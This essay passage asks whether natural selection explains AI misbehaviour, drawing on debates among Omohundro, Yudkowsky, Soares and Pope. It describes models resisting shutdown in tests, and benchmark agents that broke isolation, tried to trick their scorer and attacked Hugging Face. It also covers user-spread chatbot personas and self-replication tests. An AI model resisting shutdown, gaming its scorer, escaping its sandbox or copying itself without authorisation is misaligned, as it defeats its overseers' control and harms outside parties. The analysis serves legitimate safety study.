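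Boudry and Friederich point out that, on this view, people might have reason to fear intelligent aliens, which presumably evolved, but not the machines they build themselves. Boudry (2026) takes the same side in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. HAL, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, pleads for its life while an astronaut shuts it down.

Zador and LeCun's own examples from nature seem to support the narrower claim that evolution produces a drive for dominance where dominance has been an advantage. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, whereas the males often fight, because only the strongest get to mate. An AI might acquire a similar drive if its training or its market rewarded dominance. Hendrycks could accept nearly everything they say about animals, but he disagrees with them about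 whether AI will face selection.

### The chess robot's off switch

Self-preservation can also arise without evolution, as the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). By a "drive" he means a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless its designers counteract it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on. For similar reasons it should acquire resources, improve its algorithms, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. Omohundro thinks the same logic applies to companies and insect hives, and to almost any simple goal. A system with the goal of turning itself off would be an exception.

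Suppose the robot would expect to win 100 games this year if left on, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. Its expected number of wins is then 90. If disabling the switch would take the time it needs to win two games, doing so would raise its expected wins to 98, so a robot that counts only wins will disable the switch. If its designers deducted more than eight wins for touching the switch, it would leave the switch alone, but it might still gain by persuading the owner not to press it. Omohundro warns that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form, although he has seen no evidence that designing safe goals is extremely hard.

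Existing chess programs don't defend themselves, because they consider only moves on the board. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can predict being switched off and act to prevent it. By his argument, even these systems would be less attached to life than an animal is. A robot that wanted good chess to be played, by itself or by others, would have a reason to cooperate if its owner planned to replace it with a better player.

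Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made much the same argument when a journalist asked him whether Anthropic's Claude has a survival instinct. He replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Hinton had earlier concluded from one test that chatbots "want to survive like we do". In that test, however, people had told the chatbot to pursue a goal at all costs and described how it might copy itself to a new server. Because people supplied the goal and the means, the test can't show that the chatbot had a survival instinct.

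Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate, but an AI with a harmless goal could still resist its owners. Their reassurance also depends on people being able to choose an AI's goals.

### From sugar to contraception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use human evolution to argue that people can't choose an AI's goals by current methods. They make this argument in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they use evolution to warn against expecting, as seems natural, that repeatedly selecting friendly AIs will produce friendly AIs.

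Selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, but it gave people a liking for sex, children, status and sweet food rather than a wish to pass on genes. It did so because these likings led to more surviving offspring in the environment of the time. Technology then let people satisfy the likings without that result, for example by having sex with contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes how a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat healthily, until they invented fast food and Oreos.

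Training that rewards friendly answers might similarly give an AI some set of motives that produce friendly answers in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those motives to stop producing friendly behaviour once the AI has more options, just as human tastes stopped promoting genetic fitness. This can happen even if nothing goes wrong during training, and the AI's behaviour may give no warning beforehand.

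### But many people want children

Online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies answers the objection that people do care about reproduction by pointing out that few people try to have as many offspring as possible. Sperm banks have to pay their donors, although someone who wanted to spread their genes would gladly pay the bank. Most tyrants could have had thousands of children but didn't try.

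Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child keeps the same personality, never falls ill and lives much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be delighted, and that nearly everyone would eventually accept the treatment if it proved safe and cheap. If so, parents care about their children and not about the DNA. An AI that cared about kindness only in the way people care about their genes would eventually replace kindness with something people would find pointless.

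They add that a little real concern for humans wouldn't be enough. An AI that cared slightly about people might take almost all the resources and keep a few humans on a small preserve.

The essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* presents the same history as a success. Humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one, so in its view intelligence has helped human genes spread extremely well. If intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find ruins of extinct dinosaur or elephant civilisations. Contraception was not a sudden shock either, since people have had some kind of condom for at least 5,000 years. The essay also suggests that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, did pursue something like genetic fitness.

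Commenters on the essay object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, regardless of how many copies exist in total. One describes a gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce but makes every member of the species reproduce a little less. That gene will spread even if the species then dies out. By this relative standard, many people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing. The commenters have the better definition of fitness, but the essay still has a point about outcomes. The worst divergence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which parents discard DNA altogether, hasn't happened, and the divergence so far is compatible with a population of about eight billion people.

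It's also unclear what evolution's goal was supposed to be. Yudkowsky and Soares mention sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy, as something evolution would not have "wanted" people to like. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that making people eat energy-rich food was never evolution's goal. Selection favoured whatever eating habits led to more descendants. An AI developer, by contrast, writes down a score, which can at least be compared with what the AI later pursues.

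### Genomes, brains and weights

Quintin Pope makes the most detailed case against the precedent in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that people's indifference to genetic fitness has a specific cause that AI training lacks.

Selection changes genomes. A genome builds a brain and the circuitry that determines what the brain finds rewarding, and the brain then learns for decades without further correction from selection. Pope calculates that at a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small adjustment to the species. The reward circuitry responds to things like sugar and affection but not to genetic fitness, so it would be surprising if people had learned to want fitness.

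At every step, gradient descent changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Developers can also check that behaviour during training and change what they reward. Pope says that repeating evolution's result by the same mechanism would take an obviously dangerous design. He says a developer would have to build a learning system inside the training process, give it an objective that omits human values, let it do billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and never intervene.

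Pope also disputes the comparison between ancestral and modern humans. Yudkowsky and Soares treat people as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. But a person born today learns from today's world, so in Pope's terms ancient and modern humans are two separate training runs. Comparing a copy of a program trained on chess with another trained on draughts doesn't show how the chess-trained copy would play draughts. His argument is more convincing for opinions and habits than for a taste for sugar, which people have in any environment.

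His title refers to the *sharp left turn*, a hypothetical moment when AI abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept AI safe stop working. Human abilities took off quickly, and Pope attributes this to culture. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned died with it. If people passed on even one part in 10,000 of what they learned, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution did. AI developers already use most of their computing power for learning that the finished model retains, so Pope thinks AI has no comparable gain left to make this way. He still thinks progress could become very fast if AI did AI research or sought out its own training data. He considers the second riskier, since models get their values mostly from data.

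### Replies to Pope

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and drew several replies. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* questions his list of conditions. A learning system inside an AI could be dangerous even if nobody built it deliberately, and it would only have to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not billions of times more powerful. Supervision may also fail. Selection acts on human cultures, and in the past it kept celibate religious communities small, but cultures now change much faster than generations pass.

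The response also uses Pope's point about separate training runs against him. If what a mind wants depends so heavily on the details of its learning, then each new AI, trained on new data with new methods, could want different things from the last one. Pope expects existing safety methods to carry over to better models with ordinary engineering work, since many already work across different designs. The response accepts this as some evidence, but those designs all had similar levels of ability, and the worry is about much more capable systems.

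Its simplest argument is that if people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, optimists would surely have cited that in their favour, so the opposite finding must be some evidence against them. How strong that evidence is depends on how complete Pope's explanation is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that trained minds usually want what their training rewarded. Suppose also that human indifference to fitness had a 60% chance of arising if they usually do, and an 80% chance if they usually don't. Observing that indifference then lowers the 50% to about 43%. If Pope's explanation is complete, the two chances are equal and the observation does not change the probability.

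Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Pope that gradient descent differs greatly from natural selection, but they find the difference alarming. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the human genome as a bottleneck. The genome holds about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but their genes had no room for a complete guide to faking friendship. Making people who actually were good friends was a simpler way to get the same effect. Gradient descent has far more room. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times as much as the genome. Such a model could learn friendly responses for a huge number of situations without being friendly, just as someone can learn to predict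 what drunk people say without drinking.

This is plausible, but it makes the contraception story less useful as a forecast. If training differs too much from selection to reproduce human honesty, it may not reproduce human indifference to fitness either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise using biological analogies narrowly and with care. Human evolution still shows that a process that rewards one thing can produce minds that want other things, but one case can't establish how often that happens.

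### Breeding again

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to the book by comparing training with two other processes besides natural selection.

| Process | What it changes directly | Who decides what to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | Genomes | The breeder |
| Learning in a human lifetime | Connections in the brain | Largely inherited reward circuitry |
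| Gradient descent | A model's weights | The developer |

Gradient descent combines the precise adjustments of human learning with a breeder's freedom to choose what to reward. Human brains, by contrast, sometimes reward cruelty and cheating, and parents can't switch that off. The essay also says that a genome contains no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made people want it directly, but a modern language model can explain both genetic fitness and human welfare quite well. The essay accepts that understanding a concept doesn't make it a motive, but argues that later training can connect the concept to the model's motives, for example when a model recognises a user's irrational belief and gently disagrees.

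A developer has less control over the reward than the table suggests, because a chosen reward can favour unintended behaviour, as users' thumbs-up ratings seem to have done for GPT-4o. The essay also does not claim that friendliness produced by selection guarantees good results at higher levels of ability. It imagines superintelligent dogs that love having good owners so much that they replace humans with better ones.

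In the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, an optimist called Simplicia argues that engineers routinely train AI systems for specific tasks and get what they trained for. Her opponent expects that the goals of the first general AI will not resemble its training score at all. Simplicia has plenty of evidence, but nearly all of it comes from conditions similar to training, where Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect AI to behave well.

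Experiments on language models complicate both positions. Pope expected that training a model to do something in one situation would mainly make it do similar things in similar situations. But models trained on insecure code also misbehaved in very different situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that later training can reverse such changes, and that human personalities rarely change so much after a few recent rewards. Human evolution doesn't fit well here either, since human tastes for sugar and status have stayed much the same for thousands of years. Developers have since tried *inoculation prompting*, a method that didn't come from the analogy with evolution. They explicitly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

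### Can selection make AIs selfish if it didn't make people want fitness?

The two uses of evolution seem to conflict. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a very long period of selection for genetic fitness failed to make people want genetic fitness. Hendrycks expects selection to produce AIs with no motivation to cooperate with humans. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it is hard to see why a few years of market competition would make AI systems care about spreading themselves.

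Both can be right if selection shapes behaviour in familiar conditions without determining the motives behind it. Three AI assistants could behave identically towards every customer even if one cares about the customer, one wants approval, and one wants to avoid replacement. They would be equally fit, so the covariance between motive and fitness would be zero and selection couldn't favour one motive over another. Competition could still make all three harder to cancel, and that trait is selfish in the evolutionary sense. If the assistants later acquired their own money and computers, their different motives might lead them to behave very differently from one another.

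Selection on test scores can leave a similar gap. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a population of AI systems that pass traits on through shared data, designs and training objectives, while alignment tests select among them. In most cases the population collapsed into deceptive models, which scored highly but had little true value. No single countermeasure kept deceptive beliefs from taking over without a significant loss of fitness, but a combination raised fitness and true value while reducing deception. These results depend on how the simulation links beliefs to scores, and the simulation used no real language models.

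If the precedent is sound, the argument from competition can't rely on Hendrycks's inference from selfish behaviour to selfish motives, though it still supports predictions about which behaviour will spread. In Lo and Zhao's model, for instance, helpful AIs lose out if people reward all AIs equally, even when their help makes humanity larger and more capable, because every AI lineage shares the benefit. This result doesn't depend on what any AI wants. But an argument about behaviour alone gives no basis for predicting what AI systems would do in situations that selection never covered, and Hendrycks's account of catastrophe depends on AIs outwitting people in such situations.

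Hendrycks could keep part of the inference by arguing that AI systems might come to want whatever regularly accompanied their success, rather than success itself. People don't want to spread their genes, but many want status and power, which once helped their ancestors do so. What AI systems came to want would then depend on who selected them. An army might favour systems that want control, while *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* predicts that consumers will favour systems eager to please.

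The precedent of human evolution predicts that an AI's wants will differ from its training target, but not how they will differ. The difference could even help people, since an AI that became kind because kindness sold well might stay kind after it no longer needed customers. To conclude that an AI with unintended wants would resist or harm people, Yudkowsky and Soares also need something like Omohundro's argument.

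Continued selection would also gradually remove the mismatch. Several commenters on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* expect groups with more children to replace groups with fewer, so that people might eventually evolve to love having children more than they enjoy sex. Suppose 10% of a population has three children per couple, the rest have one and a half, and children always have as many children as their parents did. The larger families' share would rise to 64% in four generations, or about a century. Real inheritance is much less reliable, and one commenter thinks the differences in family size are mostly cultural and could disappear as societies change. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for less than three generations, so selection has had little time to act.

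AI populations could respond to selection much sooner. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents changed drastically in 25 rounds, and if competition continued at that pace, motives that hindered copying might not last long. The human precedent would then apply only to the first systems. But if one of those systems gained the power to act against people before selection had time to work, its behaviour would depend on the motives it got from training.

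## Does evolution explain how current AI systems behave?

An AI can behave like an evolved creature without having evolved, so models that resist shutdown, agents that break out of an evaluation and chatbot characters that get people to spread them can all look like products of natural selection even if they aren't. For example, HAL 9000 pleaded for its life because screenwriters wrote those lines, and a language model trained on the script could plead in much the same words.

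### When is an evolutionary explanation justified?

Explaining a behaviour by selection requires showing that it met Lewontin's conditions: it varied, copies inherited it, and it led to more copying or longer use. The copying must also have happened before the behaviour it is meant to explain. An AI that resists deletion today might leave more copies next year, but those copies can't explain why it resists today.

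Rana and Singh suggest asking of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" One of their examples is Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. The agent keeps its changes, but on its own it is more like an animal that learns than a population that evolves. It would start a lineage if someone launched new agents from its memory and kept the ones that did best.

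Explanations simpler than evolution often fit an AI system's behaviour as well. Training may have rewarded the behaviour, the model may be imitating something people wrote, or the behaviour may help it achieve a goal someone assigned. These causes can work together, and none requires selection among a population of AI systems.

### Resistance to shutdown in tests

In a typical laboratory test, researchers give a model a task, let it find out that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, and see whether it interferes. Some models do. Researchers may repeat the test hundreds of times, but the runs are not successive generations, because each starts from the same weights and avoiding shutdown in one run doesn't add copies of the model to the next.

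Selection could still have acted earlier if developers had tended to keep models that resisted replacement and drop those that accepted it. But developers have good reason to do the opposite, and the test results alone can't show that such selection took place.

An assigned goal explains the behaviour more directly, for the reason Omohundro gave with his chess robot. In the computer scientist Stuart Russell's words, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected, whereas natural selection has a proven record of producing selfish creatures. That is a fair point about AI in general, but natural selection can explain a model's behaviour only if it has acted on that model's ancestors.

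Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one part of the test at a time. Suppose a model interferes with shutdown in 40 of 100 runs when its task would be left unfinished. If that falls to five when a replacement will finish the task, the goal of finishing it explains most of the resistance. If it falls to five only when the researchers remove details that resemble a science-fiction plot, imitation is the better explanation. If neither change reduces the interference, they would need to look at what the model's training rewarded.

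### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

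Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and that stealing answers was a less important motive. Platformer, a technology newsletter, corrected its earlier account of the motive as a result. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents hoped to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared computers and passwords, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

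The agents believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they got their answers. It didn't, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone. They were pursuing a passing score, which was the goal OpenAI had assigned, by means they recognised were not allowed.

Selection among these agents can't explain the attack. OpenAI launched them, about 95% of those involved ran on the same internal model, and joining the attack didn't lead to an agent being copied.

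Some agents did behave in ways that resembled kin selection. They risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the other agents. One agreed to an experiment that another agent had called "permadeath". Hendrycks had predicted such sacrifices between copies of the same AI. But Hamilton's rule explains a sacrifice by the past success of similar sacrifices, and nobody has shown such a history for these agents. An OpenAI researcher suggested a simpler explanation to Wijk and colleagues, that the agents may have learned in training to collaborate in certain situations.

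The agents that made these sacrifices also gave up less than it appears, because several thought they had already ruined their chances of passing. Another agent cancelled a risky experiment because it might have hurt its own score. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether such an AI would resist being turned off if being turned off would prevent it from getting a good score. The agents' behavior doesn't answer this question, but some gave up their own continued operation when they thought doing so would help others get a good score, which would be odd if survival were their main aim.

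Training may explain more of the agents' behaviour than their goal does. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. If the boards helped them score well, gradient descent would have strengthened the habit of looking for them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such behaviour, but OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded that question.

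The agents' customs changed in a way that was closer to evolution. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox for replies, and nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and its mailbox received messages. Another agent looked at a mailbox of this type and copied the design. Wijk and colleagues counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. Within a few days, the customs had varied, passed from agent to agent and differed in success. But the agents had reasons for what they copied, such as avoiding clutter, so the customs spread more like a good idea in an office than by blind selection.

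OpenAI had also, in effect, tested the role of inheritance when it erased the messages on an earlier board on 6 July. Two days later, agents started new ones. They sought out other agents again without any inherited messages, which suggests that this tendency came from the model and its impossible tasks. The mailbox design, by contrast, spread at least partly by copying.

These findings are preliminary. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from the real causes of its behaviour.

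### The campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back a few days later, after users protested. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who mourned the model as they would a friend or lover.

People's attachment to GPT-4o kept it in use for longer, which comes closer to selection than the attack on Hugging Face does. AI models differ in how attached people become to them, a restored model can have the same weights as before, and the longer use raised GPT-4o's fitness.

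But the campaign can't explain how GPT-4o got those traits, because the model already had them when the campaign began. They came from its training, which at one stage rewarded it for getting users' approval.

Lopez at first thought GPT-4o had been lucky to inspire such a successful campaign, but later became less sure it was luck. Lopez also warns that future models will know the tactic works. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o planned anything. People had their own reasons to protest, as they would if someone took away their dog. A later model that had read about the campaign might cultivate loyal users on purpose, but it would be pursuing a goal with a tactic learned from human text.

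Selection would start to shape AI if campaigns like the one that brought back GPT-4o kept succeeding and new models resembled the ones people saved. Suppose companies retire half of their ordinary models each year but only a quarter of the ones people love, and that new models include the two kinds in the same proportions as the survivors. If loved models start as 10% of the total, they would make up 46% after five years. But one campaign is far too little to establish such a trend, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o again.

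### Personas that users spread

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* mainly describes a pattern that Lopez studied by manually searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Typically, ChatGPT adopts a persona that claims to be self-aware, and the user comes to believe they have awakened it. The two then post together about spirals, recursion and AI consciousness, so Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

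Some users share "seeds", prompts meant to call up such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Others make "spores", records of a particular persona that let it continue in a new conversation or on a different model. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that personas led users into such projects in about 30% of cases.

Seeds vary, and people can copy them exactly. Lopez tried a few, and about half the time they produced a suitable persona, even in the model that replaced GPT-4o. So there is variation and a fair amount of heredity, but no count shows whether the seeds that work best also spread furthest. People design and test seeds before sharing them, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection.

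The personas could instead have a common source. The vast majority of Lopez's cases began with GPT-4o. Almost none dated from before January 2025, and the number jumped around the beginning of April, shortly after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. Some users suspected theft when they saw other people post what they had thought were their own insights, but the same model had probably told them all similar things. The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, which Lopez attributes to GPT-4o's retirement.

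Simple arithmetic from epidemiology can help distinguish spread from a common source. Suppose GPT-4o creates 1,000 new personas a week unprompted, and each persona leads to an average of 0.3 more the following week through shared seeds. The total settles at about 1,430 new personas a week, 30% of them from sharing. If GPT-4o disappears, the number drops to 429 the next week, then 129, then 39. But if each persona led to 1.2 more, the number would keep growing without GPT-4o. The decline after August fits the first pattern better, although GPT-4o's quick return complicates the comparison.

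*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that builds on Lopez's work, argues that the replicator is a pattern of information in models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore sincerely want a peaceful life with its user while the pattern behind it spread by exploiting people. As with the liver fluke, the behaviour is weak evidence of motive.

One commenter on Lopez's post rejects the comparison with parasites, arguing that users who think a persona is conscious and suffering may simply be misguided altruists who want to help it. The commenter says Lopez's approach is like describing Christianity as a text that infects hosts without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replies that a fungus infecting an ant would still be a parasite even if the ant felt happy and wanted to share the feeling. Both can be right, since selection could favour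 personas that inspire altruism, but predicting which ones will do so requires knowing what people believe and why. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is unplanned parasitism by personas that are mostly not malicious.

### From one copy to a lasting population

The personas depend on people to pass them on, and OpenAI decided how many agents to run. For evolution to occur as in the ecosystem scenario, AI systems would have to be able to keep copying themselves without such human involvement.

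The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. Models did best at early steps such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and keep access to them. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and found no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

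RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately, in a closed environment with simulated versions of some outside services. A model that can't do all the steps probably can't replicate itself, but the UK AI Security Institute doesn't claim that a model that passes every test could put them together. If replication took four independent steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout.

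Citing more recent results, Müller and colleagues report that AI systems have replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by breaking into other computers. These results don't necessarily contradict the institute's finding. An agent might copy itself as a step in another task without anyone asking for a copy, and the institute's report covers only models released up to October 2025.

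A population of AI systems that copy themselves can last only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successful copy before someone deletes it. Suppose a system tries to replicate once a week and succeeds 13% of the time. If defenders find and delete each copy after five weeks on average, it leaves an average of 0.65 successors, and the population dies out. If they take ten weeks, it leaves 1.3, and the population grows. Faster detection could therefore prevent a lasting population even if the systems became somewhat better at copying themselves.

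Even a growing population would not evolve if every copy had identical weights, prompts and memory, because selection would have no differences to act on. This is true of most computer viruses. The agents' mailboxes suggest that notes and instructions could provide heritable differences more easily than weights could. But the agents' customs spread on computers that OpenAI was paying for, and many of the agents stopped running on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down.

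### What the evolutionary account adds

Selection can explain why most of the bacteria in a hospital resist an antibiotic, but not why a particular mutation occurred in one cell. Similarly, it is useful for predicting which traits will become common across many AI systems over time, but much less useful for explaining why one agent joined an attack. The agent's goal and what its training rewarded will usually explain that better.

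The evolutionary account is most useful when nobody intends the overall result. A user who asks OpenAI to keep a beloved chatbot isn't trying to make all chatbots harder to retire, but many such requests could have that effect. Explanations based on one model's goals would leave out this effect.

Some observations would favour selection over its rivals:

| Observation | Why the rivals don't predict it |
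|---|---|
| Spiral Personas keep multiplying on other models long after GPT-4o has gone | If GPT-4o were the source, they should dwindle |
| After platforms block certain symbols, variants that already lacked them take over | Deliberate evasion would more often produce new disguises designed for the block |
| Resistance to shutdown rises from version to version, mostly in lines where resistant versions stayed in use longer | Goals and training rewards would predict no such difference if they were the same in every line |
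| A trait spreads among agents that share prompts, but not among similar agents that don't | Imitation of human text should affect both groups |

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that patterns that depend on a long relationship with one user should become milder, because they survive only if that user keeps functioning. Patterns that spread by getting into the training data of future models can do more harm and still spread, since a user only has to upload the text once. Different strains should therefore specialise in different routes. If the personas still look much the same in late 2026, the essay counts that as evidence against strong selection, although it allows that a small population might need longer to diverge.

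To test any of this, researchers would need to know which systems and prompts descended from which. AI companies can record this for their own models. But when strangers share and edit a prompt on Reddit, someone would have to reconstruct its lineage from old posts, and nobody seems to have tried that on a large scale.
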